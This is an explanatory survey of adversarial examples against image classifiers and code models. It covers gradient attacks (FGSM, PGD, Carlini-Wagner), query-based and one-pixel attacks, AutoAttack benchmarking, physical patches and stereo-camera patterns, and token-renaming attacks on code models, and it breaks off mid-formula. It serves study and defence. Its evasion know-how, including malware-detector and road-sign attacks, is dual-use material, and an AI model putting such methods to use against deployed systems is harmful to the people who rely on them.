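# Small input changes that cause large errors in image classifiers and code models

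## What counts as a small change to an image or a program

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, within set limits, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer although the right answer has not changed. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to see, and an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes) names the wrong object. Models that analyze source code fail in a similar way. Renaming one variable doesn't affect what a program does, but it may change the model's answer. Researchers have studied the image case since 2013 and the code case since about 2019.

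### How a model gets from input to answer

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has three numbers, for red, green and blue, ranging from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness). Most software divides these numbers by 255 to give a scale from 0 to 1. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes such as cat and truck, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each contains 3,072 numbers. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528.

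A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and outputs a new list of numbers. The lists from the middle layers are the model's representation of the picture. The last layer turns this representation into a probability for each class, and the model outputs the class with the highest probability.

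A feature is a property of the input that the model computes and uses, such as a stripe or an ear. One reason to picture a feature as a direction in the representation, rather than as a single number, comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the pictures that most raised a single number in the representation, then the pictures that most raised a random weighted mix of the numbers. The second set looked as coherent as the first.

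A program needs more preparation than an image. Software first splits the text into tokens (names, symbols, keywords) and often parses it into a syntax tree, whose inner nodes are constructs such as loops and conditions and whose leaves are names and constants. Some models process the tokens in order, while others process paths through the tree. *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) turns the tree into a graph by adding links, such as those between successive uses of the same variable. The model then typically uses a large table to replace each token with its embedding, a list of numbers set during training. Its layers process these numbers much as they would for an image.

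Training sets the weights. It needs a loss, a single number $J(\theta, x, y)$ that is small when a model with weights $\theta$ gives the right answer $y$ a high probability on input $x$. The usual choice is minus the logarithm of that probability: at 98% the loss is 0.02, at 1% it is 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, which say how fast the loss rises or falls as each number changes. Training repeatedly takes a small step downhill in the weights,

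$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta J(\theta_t, x, y),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size such as 0.001. An attacker can use the same machinery on the other side. As Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, explain, the attacker holds the weights still and takes the slopes with respect to the input. For a CIFAR-10 picture that yields 3,072 slopes, one for each brightness value.

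An attacker can use the slope of the loss directly on pixels because a pixel value can change by a small amount. A stored image has only 256 levels per value, but steps of 1/255 are fine enough to treat the scale as continuous. Tokens have no such scale. The name `hex` is an entry number in a model's vocabulary, say 4,012, and entry 4,013 may be unrelated. No name lies a tenth of the way from `hex` to `color`. The slope of the loss with respect to an entry number is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker learns nothing from it.

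Yefet and colleagues represent each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table picks out the token's row, so the model's output stays the same, but the loss now has a slope for every entry in the vocabulary. These slopes are only a rough guide to which swap will work, so the attacker still has to replace one whole token with another and run the model again to check.

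### One definition for both cases

Take a model $f$ and an input $x$ with right answer $y$, which the model gets right, so $f(x) = y$. Write $\Delta(x)$ for the perturbation set, meaning all the changes that the attacker may make to $x$, and $x + \delta$ for the input after the change $\delta$. For pixels the plus sign is ordinary addition. For programs it means "apply this edit". An adversarial example is then any input

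$$x' = x + \delta \quad \text{with} \quad \delta \in \Delta(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq y.$$

The formula leaves out the condition that the right answer for $x'$ must still be $y$; otherwise the model has made no mistake. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, make this condition explicit with a labelling oracle, which in practice is a panel of people who say what each input shows. On the broadest definition, an adversarial example is any input made so that the model and the oracle disagree. This definition is cleaner, but someone would have to consult the oracle about every candidate, so researchers instead choose a perturbation set for which they have a general reason to think that no permitted change alters the right answer. That reason is human judgement for images and the rules of the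 programming language for programs.

### Images: a ball around the picture

The usual perturbation set for images is a ball, all the changes whose size under some norm stays within a budget:

$$\Delta(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\}.$$

The L-infinity norm of a change to an image is the largest amount by which any single pixel value changes. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker under an L2 limit can change a few pixels a lot or all of them slightly. Under either norm, the altered image must also stay within the valid brightness range.

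*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses the most common setting for CIFAR-10, an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Each of an image's 3,072 values can go up or down by at most 8 brightness levels, about 3% of the range, so a value of 128 may end anywhere from 120 to 136. With up to 17 options per value, there are up to $17^{3072}$ different pictures within this budget of a single photograph.

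The argument for using a norm ball to define small changes comes from Szegedy and colleagues, who argued that imperceptibly tiny changes do not normally alter what a picture shows. This is a fine rule of thumb, but a norm can greatly overstate or understate how different two pictures look to people. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation, which has a large norm even though a viewer can barely detect it. Deleting a few important edges has a small norm but can change the look of the picture a great deal.

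Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured the mismatch between pixel norms and human perception. Participants increased the strength of a change to an animal photograph until they judged it just noticeable. The analysis included the 42 who passed the attention checks. When the change covered a patch of 8 by 12 pixels in the middle of a cat picture, the median participant noticed it at 35 brightness levels, compared with 12 for a patch of 101 by 101 pixels. The L-infinity norm depends only on the number of levels, so it does not match what people notice.

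Other pixel norms also fail to match what people notice. A change to 288 red values around the cat's eyes became noticeable at 37 levels, while a change to 288 red values scattered at random became noticeable at 62. At equal strength, the two changes have the same size under every pixel norm. When every value in a picture of a macaw changed at once, the median L2 threshold was equivalent to about 8.5 levels per value, so a change of 8/255 is close to the threshold for noticing it, at least for that pattern.

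However, the participants could flip back to the original to compare, and people can notice a change and still name the object correctly. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the word "imperceptible" than against the assumption that the right answer stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues challenged that assumption using MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. They changed 20 pixels in an image of a 3 so that human readers saw a 5, while overly rigid models still classified it as a 3.

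They also tested a model that was mathematically proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images when each pixel changed by up to 0.4. Within that limit, they made images intended to look like a different digit to people. The model agreed with the human labellers on 60% of the images made by an algorithm and 12% of those made by hand. It made these errors because it kept its original answer, as certified, even when people saw a different digit.

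A budget of 0.4 is 102 brightness levels, however, which is a large change to a photograph. The result is evidence against using large budgets on simple pictures. Neither experiment suggests that a change of 8 levels would make a person see a cat as a truck. A better measure of distance is also hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues prove that any measure that always ranks pictures of the same class as closer than pictures of another class would amount to a perfect classifier.

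### Programs: everything that computes the same thing

Any change to a program's code is visible to someone reading it, even one as simple as renaming `hex` to `color`. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) therefore requires that the changed program behave the same as the original, rather than look the same. The changes in the perturbation set produce programs that compute what the original computes, as determined by the rules of the programming language.

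No procedure can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so attackers choose from a list of edits known to preserve a program's behavior, called semantics-preserving transformations. Yefet and colleagues allow two, renaming a local variable and declaring an unused one, because neither requires any analysis of the program. Renaming must change the declaration and every use, and the new name must not clash with an existing one.

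Ramakrishnan and colleagues allow eight kinds of edit, including unrolling a loop, wrapping code in an error handler and inserting a print statement, although printing an extra line does, strictly, change the program's behavior. They limit the size of a change by letting the attacker apply a fixed number $k$ of edits in sequence. Even a single edit can be made in many ways. If it renames all the arguments of a function with three arguments, a vocabulary of 10,000 names allows about $10^{12}$ combinations.

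How certain it is that an edit preserves the correct answer depends on what the model has to predict. Bielik and Vechev chose types (whether an expression is a number, a string and so on), for which the TypeScript compiler supplies the correct answer. In one of their examples, renaming the parameter `hex` to `color` changes no types, yet the model now labels the parameter a number and the result of a substring call a boolean, each with a score of 0.9, when both are strings. Bielik and Vechev can even permit edits that change what the program does, such as replacing one numerical constant with another, because the type stays the same.

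Errors are less clear-cut when a model guesses a method's name from its body, because the right answer is defined as the name the original programmer chose. Ramakrishnan and colleagues show a method that the model code2seq correctly names `indexOfTarget`. After they add some logging lines, the model predicts `search`. This counts as an error, even though `search` is a plausible name for code that looks for the index of a target.

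Renaming poses a further difficulty because names carry information for readers. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (2024) cites a 2022 argument by Yang and colleagues that adversarial programs should preserve the natural meaning of the code as well as its operation. If a list of prices is renamed `password`, the program runs as before, but the name will mislead a colleague too. A model's mistake on such a program is easier to excuse than a mistake caused by invisible pixel noise, because the model has lost evidence that is usually good.

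### From PDF files to source code

Spammers were adding innocent words to their messages to get past filters well before anyone attacked image classifiers. Gradient-based evasion goes back to Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), whose *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* is a 2013 conference paper that went online four years later. They made a classifier read a handwritten 3 as a 7, and also attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Removing content from a PDF tends to break it, so they let the attacker only add keywords. This is close to the rule for code, where the altered file must still do its job. Against a linear support vector machine, an older type of classifier, five to ten extra keywords got malicious files through almost every time. An attacker who could not see the classifier and trained a stand-in on 100 sample files did only slightly worse.

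Szegedy and colleagues showed the problem in deep networks in December 2013 and coined the term "adversarial examples". For every network and every picture they studied, they found a nearly indistinguishable picture that the network got wrong. On MNIST, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made digits hardly readable but still left 51% of answers correct, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 left none correct. Many of the altered pictures also misled networks trained on different data. The definition for images has barely changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example as an input that is very close to a real one but produces a wrong output.

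Yefet and colleagues extended adversarial attacks to code models in 2019, followed in February 2020 by Ramakrishnan and colleagues and by Bielik and Vechev. Earlier work had shown that ordinary refactoring lowers the accuracy of code models. The newer papers added an attacker who searches for the most harmful edit.

### How to score an attack

A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call these error-specific and error-generic. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, but a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) further separates black-box attackers who see the model's scores from those who see only its final decision. A black-box attacker can still use gradients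 by training a stand-in model, attacking that, and hoping the result transfers to the target.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. Salvatore and colleagues report a standard network with 94.78% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% robust accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that the attack turns wrong or, if it is targeted, turns into the chosen answer. A model with 90% ordinary accuracy that loses 60% of its correct answers to an untargeted attack therefore has a robust accuracy of 36%.

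Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. An input is robust if no permitted change makes the model err, but nobody can test all $17^{3072}$ permitted pictures. Researchers instead run a set of strong attacks and count an input as robust if all of them fail. A better attack may later succeed on some of these inputs, which would lower the measured accuracy.

In tests by Biggio and colleagues in 2013, neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than support vector machines, because the gradient was nearly flat around most malicious files and the search stalled. When the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards legitimate files, many more malicious files evaded the same networks. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments on code, wrapping code in an error handler lowered code2seq's F1, an accuracy score out of 100, by 1.4 points when the names in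 the handler were random and by 7.8 points when they were chosen using the gradient.

### The question in dispute

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) suggested in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, based on the early findings, that classifiers that do excellently on test data "are not learning the true underlying concepts" that determine the right label.

The errors alone don't establish this, though it may be true. When an answer flips after a change that should not matter, something in the model's processing has responded to the change, but the flip doesn't reveal what. The model may have a usable concept of a cat, with every picture lying close to some wrong class. It may be using real regularities that people ignore, or storing more features than it has room for, so that they interfere. In March 2026 Salvatore and colleagues still described the origins of adversarial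 examples as mysterious. The dispute is over what these errors show about the representations that models have learned, and whether a misread photograph and a misread program show the same thing.

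## How pixel attacks on image classifiers work

An attacker who wants a classifier to misname a picture $x$ looks for the permitted change that raises the loss the most:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} J(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

Every practical attack only approximates the true maximum, because nobody can find it for a network of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no known method does it in a practical time as the problem grows.

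### One step along the sign of the gradient

A linear classifier with four inputs is small enough to attack by hand. Give it the weights $(2, -1, 3, -2)$ and the input $(0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6)$. Its score is each weight times its input, added up:

$$2(0.5) - 1(0.4) + 3(0.3) - 2(0.6) = 0.3.$$

The classifier answers "yes" because the score is above zero. Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most 0.05. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker subtracts 0.05 from every input with a positive weight and adds 0.05 to every input with a negative weight, which gives $(0.45, 0.45, 0.25, 0.65)$. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 times the size of the input's weight, for a total of $0.05 \times (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.4$. The new score is $-0.1$, so the classifier answers "no".

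Of the 16 ways to move the four inputs up or down by 0.05 each, only this one takes the score below zero (one other brings it exactly to zero). Random noise does little harm because its effects on the score mostly cancel. An attacker chooses changes that all move the score in the same direction, an advantage that grows with the number of inputs.

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, applies this rule to any network. The gradient of the loss plays the part of the weights:

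$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. An L-infinity budget lets each pixel value move by up to $\epsilon$ independently, so it makes sense to move values with gentle slopes as far as those with steep slopes. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead computes the loss for the chosen wrong answer and changes the image to reduce it.

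On a linear classifier, the method finds the most damaging change within the budget. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, it raised the error rate of a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99% at $\epsilon = 0.25$. On a deep network, it may miss the most damaging change because it assumes that the loss keeps rising at the same slope to the edge of the budget, but this assumption is often good enough for the attack to work. At the same budget, a maxout network, a type of deep network, misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%.

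A budget of 0.25 lets each pixel change by up to 64 brightness levels, so the changes were easy to see. The paper justifies this budget by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and that people still read the altered digits easily. The method's main advantage is that it needs only one gradient calculation per picture, about as much work as a single training step on that picture.

### Many small steps

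The fast gradient sign method uses slopes measured at the original picture. A few brightness levels away, the slopes of a deep network may point elsewhere. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes a small step, measures the slopes again, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range. For example, suppose a pixel has a value of 128, the budget is 8 levels and each step is 2. If the slope stays positive, the value reaches 136 after four steps, and the projection undoes the fifth. If the slope turns negative after three steps, the value starts to fall from 134. A single large step can't change direction in this way.

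The search usually begins at a random point within the budget rather than at the picture itself, and an attacker can run it several times from different points and keep the best result. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) compared one step with many on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained on adversarial examples to make it resistant. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. With a budget of 8 levels, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps.

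A search that only moves toward higher loss can get stuck at a local maximum well below the highest loss possible. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test pictures. The runs ended at clearly different altered pictures, but the final losses were close together, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

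Their own results show that more steps and starting points still caused slightly more errors. On a resistant MNIST network, an attack with 40 steps and one starting point left 93.2% of answers correct, while one with 100 steps and 20 starting points left 89.3% correct. The conjecture also assumes that the gradient carries usable information, which later proved false for many published defences.

### The smallest change that works

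PGD fixes a limit on the size of the change and searches for the largest loss within it. An attacker can instead fix the wrong answer and search for the smallest change that produces it. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues did this by looking for the smallest $\|\delta\|_2$ such that $f(x + \delta) = t$, where $t$ is the target class, and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1.

The condition $f(x + \delta) = t$, which says that the classifier assigns the changed image to the target class, is either true or false, so it has no slope to follow. The attack replaces it with a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the target class, then tries different weights to find the smallest change that still produces the target class.

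Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept this plan and tested seven ways of writing the second term. The best of them gives the problem

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x + \delta) - Z_t(x + \delta), \; 0\Big).$$

$Z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, before the last layer turns scores into probabilities. If "cat" scores 5 and the target "truck" scores 3, the second term is 2. Once "truck" scores higher than every other class, the term drops to zero, and the search then only shrinks the change to the image. Replacing the zero in the formula with a negative number makes the search continue until the network gives the wrong answer with high confidence.

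The constant $c$ sets how much weight the search gives to causing an error relative to keeping the change small. If $c$ is too low, the search does not change the picture, and if it is too high, the search takes large, greedy steps and ends with a bigger change than necessary. The attack finds a good value by repeatedly halving the range, with up to 10,000 search steps at each value.

The usual loss performs badly here because the slope of the probabilities is tiny when a network is almost certain of the right answer. Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope of about one millionth at the original picture and one half at the nearest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search is then about a million times too large by the end. The raw scores change at a fairly steady rate between the two pictures, so a single constant works with them throughout.

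To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack searches over a new variable $w_i$ for each value, instead of over $\delta$, and sets $x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the result stays between 0 and 1 without projection.

The attack has three versions, which measure the change to an image by its L2 norm, its L-infinity norm, or its L0 norm, the number of pixels changed. The L0 version starts by allowing every pixel to change, then repeatedly freezes the one that contributes least until the attack no longer works. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with randomly chosen target classes, all three versions succeeded on every one of 1,000 test pictures. The L0 attack changed an average of 13 of the 1,024 pixels. The L2 attack made an average L2 change of 0.33, equivalent to about 1.5 brightness levels per color value if spread evenly.

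The fast gradient sign method reached the target class on only 51% of these pictures, however large a change was allowed. Repeating the sign step raised that to 100%, with an average maximum change of 0.014, compared with 0.013 for the new L-infinity attack. Most of the improvement under that norm therefore comes from taking many steps. The new attack's more elaborate formula has a clearer advantage under L0 and L2, where earlier attacks needed changes two to ten times as large.

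The attack became well known for breaking defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Defensive distillation trains a network with its raw scores divided by a constant, such as 100, then removes the division. The network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger to compensate, so once the division is removed, it gives its answers probabilities so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

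Attacks that followed the gradient of the usual loss therefore had no usable gradient, although adversarial examples still existed. Researchers call this false safety "gradient masking." Carlini and Wagner found an adversarial example for every picture they tried. The average L2 change on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.33 to 0.60. Their summary describes this as "slightly worse," which understates the increase, but the change was still under 3 brightness levels per value.

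### Attacks that only ask for answers

A black-box attacker who has no stand-in model can submit altered pictures to the target model and read the scores it returns.

The attacker could use the queries to estimate the gradient by slightly raising, then lowering, each pixel value in turn and recording how the loss changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so one gradient takes $2 \times 3{,}072 = 6{,}144$ queries, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

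Random search usually takes fewer queries. In the Square Attack, the attacker proposes a random square-shaped change within the budget, queries the model, and keeps the change only if it brings the model closer to an error. Croce and Hein (2020) adopted this attack for their tests in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, allowing it 5,000 queries per picture.

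Against a resistant network by Mądry and colleagues, this attack left 53.1% of answers correct, compared with about 44% for the best attacks that use gradients. Knowing the network's weights therefore lowered accuracy by about nine more percentage points. On MNIST, the Square Attack was often the strongest attack of all, even though it does not use gradients. Attacks without gradients also have an advantage when a defence has made the gradient useless.

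### Why the standard test combines four attacks

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of defences and tested most of them with PGD or something weaker. Croce and Hein identified two common reasons why PGD fails. One is the fixed step size, which the tester has to choose and can easily choose badly. The other is the usual loss, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_x J = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x Z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x Z_i,$$

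where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$. When $p_y$ is almost 1, every other probability is almost 0 and both terms vanish. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 changes none of its answers, yet it is enough to produce this effect, as defensive distillation did.

Their replacement loss, the difference of logits ratio, doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. For a correctly classified picture with its scores in descending order $Z_{(1)}, Z_{(2)}, Z_{(3)}$ and so on, it is

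$$-\frac{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(2)}}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}.$$

Scores of 10, 7 and 4 give $-3/6 = -0.5$. Multiplying all three scores by 100 still gives −0.5, but it raises the probability of the top class from 95% to a value that a computer rounds to 100%.

Auto-PGD adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far.

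AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence: Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the difference of logits ratio loss, FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the Square Attack. Each attack runs only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier attacks.

The table shows why one attack is not enough. It gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test pictures that each of four networks still classified correctly in Croce and Hein's tests, at a budget of 8/255 or just below. The first network is from Mądry and colleagues, and the others are defences published in 2019 and 2020 by Atzmon and colleagues, Wang and Zhang, and Xiao and colleagues.

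| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, usual loss | Auto-PGD, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

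For the first network, the choice of gradient attack hardly matters, which fits the conjecture about PGD. The second network is easily fooled, but attacks that use the usual loss almost never succeed against it. On the last network, FAB finds no errors, while gradient-free random search does better than both versions of Auto-PGD.

Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 networks had lower robust accuracy than their original papers reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, the two results differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used an attack with 180 restarts that required far more computation.

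RobustBench, a public ranking of resistant models, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test in the same year, mainly because AutoAttack has no settings to adjust. Croce and colleagues can therefore run the same test on every submission without relying on the model's developers. They also fix the budgets at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

RobustBench excludes networks whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, networks whose answers are partly random, and networks that run a search before answering, because no fixed set of attacks measures them reliably. Developers could also tune a defence specifically to resist these four attacks. Croce and colleagues therefore accept results from attacks designed for a single model, and list the lower accuracy when such an attack does better.

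Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test, but it remains a standard one. Salvatore and colleagues used it to measure the robust accuracies they published in March 2026. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) still described RobustBench as the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness.

### Invisible changes: the ostrich and the panda

The best-known early failures are individual pictures published by Szegedy and colleagues, who used their smallest-change method to attack AlexNet, an early deep network trained on ImageNet. They showed randomly chosen photographs that the network had classified correctly, each next to an altered copy that it classified as an ostrich. The average change over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 brightness levels, and they had to magnify the differences tenfold to show them in print.

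In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a single fast gradient sign step made GoogLeNet, also trained on ImageNet, classify a panda as a gibbon. Each pixel value changed by at most 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest brightness difference an 8-bit image file can store. The ostrich examples had required a search with many steps for each picture, so the panda mattered mostly as proof that one gradient could be enough. It is a single example, however, and the high error rates in the same paper come from much larger pixel changes.

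Carlini and Wagner tested pixel attacks systematically on the Inception v3 network, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They write that they could obtain any label they wanted by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, which is one brightness level, but their averages for specific labels are somewhat higher. The largest change to any value averaged about 1 level when any wrong label would do, 1.5 levels for a randomly chosen label, and 2.6 levels for the hardest labels they tried. The attack succeeded every time, and changes of this size are well below what people notice.

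### A visible change to one pixel

A change can also be easy to see but limited to a small part of the picture. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed only one pixel, but could give it any colour. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels can be changed this way in about 17 billion ways, too many to try one by one.

The one-pixel attack chooses which pixel to change, and its new color, using differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidate solutions without using gradients. Each candidate is a list of five numbers: the pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its red, green and blue values. The search begins with 400 random candidates and creates 400 new ones in each round by mixing existing ones. A new candidate replaces its predecessor if the model gives the target class a higher probability. The search stops after at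 most 100 rounds, so a single attack may need around 40,000 queries.

"One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" tested three common types of network on 500 pictures each, trying all nine wrong classes for every picture. On a version of CIFAR-10 from the competition site Kaggle, changing one pixel produced at least one wrong class for 64% to 73% of the pictures, depending on the network. That version includes pictures with blurring, rotation and random bad pixels. On the original CIFAR-10 pictures, under somewhat tighter attack conditions, the rates were 23% to 35%, which are a better guide to results on clean photographs.

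In tests on ImageNet, altering one pixel out of 51,529 changed AlexNet's classification of 16% of the images. The wrong class received an average probability of only 23%, which suggests that for many of these images the top classes already had similar probabilities before the change.

An L-infinity budget of 8/255 rules out nearly all of these one-pixel changes, and a limit of one pixel rules out everything PGD does. A network that resists one kind of attack therefore may not resist the other. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) notes that a network vulnerable to the usual attacks may withstand the one-pixel attack, and vice versa.

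### Patches, stickers and a printed turtle

In all the tests so far, the attacker edits the image file that the classifier receives. A physical attacker can alter only the object or its surroundings, which a camera then photographs. Distance, angle, lighting and printer colours shift pixel values by far more than 8 levels, which can destroy a finely tuned pattern. However, Carlini and Wagner mention earlier work in which adversarial images still caused errors after being photographed.

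To make a pattern that survives the camera, an attacker can optimize it for many viewing conditions at once:

$$\max_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[J(\theta, t(x + \delta), y)\big].$$

Each $t$ is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of scale or brightness, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all of them. In practice, the attacker draws a few transformations at every step and averages their gradients. This technique, called expectation over transformation, is also useful against classifiers that add randomness to their own processing, for which Croce and Hein average 20 gradients per step.

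Athalye and colleagues used this technique to design the surface colours of a 3D-printed toy turtle. An ImageNet classifier labelled it a rifle from most viewpoints, although people could easily see that it was a turtle. The pattern covers the whole shell and is visible on close inspection.

In 2017, Brown and colleagues presented the adversarial patch, an attack that is easy to see. It changes only the pixels inside the patch, but can set them to any value. They optimized a brightly coloured round patch over many photographs, positions, sizes and angles, so the attacker doesn't need to know in advance what else will be in the picture. When they placed a printed copy beside a banana, the classifier labelled the image "toaster".

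Eykholt and colleagues (2018) stuck black and white rectangles on a real stop sign, in places where a passer-by might take them for graffiti. A road sign classifier then labeled it a speed limit sign, in photographs from various distances and angles and in video from a moving car. The test used a stand-alone classifier instead of a complete driving system, so it doesn't establish that a car would have failed to stop.

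The patch and the stickers would fail any test based on a small norm. They count as adversarial examples only in the broader sense that a person still sees a banana on a table or a stop sign. They are evidence that a small region can outweigh the rest of the picture, which is a different weakness from sensitivity to changes of one or two brightness levels across the whole image.

### Striped patterns that distort distance

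Physical attacks now extend to systems that do something other than name objects. A team led by Sara Rampazzi, whose work appears in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), studied stereo cameras, which vehicles and robots use to judge distance. Two cameras side by side photograph the same scene, and software matches each point in one picture with the same point in the other. The nearer the point, the more it shifts between the two:

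$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{focal length} \times \text{gap between cameras}}{\text{shift}}.$$

Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the gap is 0.2 metres. A shift of 10 pixels then means a distance of 20 metres. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour, measure the shift as 20 pixels and calculate a distance of 10 metres.

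The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger automatic braking. They showed that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. They also tested their proposed defences in simulation and on a real vehicle at the university's test site. The announcement contains no success rates, and the team will present the study at a security conference in November 2026, so it isn't yet clear how reliably the attack works at different distances or in daylight.

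Anyone standing behind the vehicle could see the pattern, and the attack involves no limit on brightness levels, so this is not a small pixel change. Ordinary objects, such as the regular slats of a fence, can cause the same error without an attacker. The team found the weakness in both traditional matching algorithms and AI models, so a network's learned features cannot be the whole cause.

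## How token attacks on code models work

PGD changes a picture in many small steps, but a name such as `array` can't change by a small amount, and the slope of the loss with respect to its entry number in the vocabulary is zero almost everywhere. A name's embedding can change by a small amount because it is a list of decimal numbers, but almost every point between two embeddings corresponds to no name.

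### Why a small step does not reach a new name

In a model whose embeddings contain only two numbers, the name `array` might be at (0.5, 0.2), `temp` at (0.3, 1.0) and `ttypes` at (−1.0, 1.0). The attacker wants to lower the loss for a wrong answer, and the slopes of that loss at `array` are (2, −1). Subtracting 0.1 times the slopes from the embedding of `array` gives (0.3, 0.3). The nearest name is still `array`, so the program doesn't change. Subtracting 0.3 times the slopes instead gives (−0.1, 0.5), which is slightly closer to `temp` than to `array`. The attacker now has a new name, but it was chosen mainly because it was nearby.

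Yefet and colleagues describe this nearest-neighbour method and object that nothing guarantees it takes the best step. Their own attack, Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs (DAMP), scores every name in the vocabulary at once. If $\bar v$ is the variable's one-hot vector, the slope of the loss for name $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \bar v_i} = e_i \cdot \nabla_e J,$$

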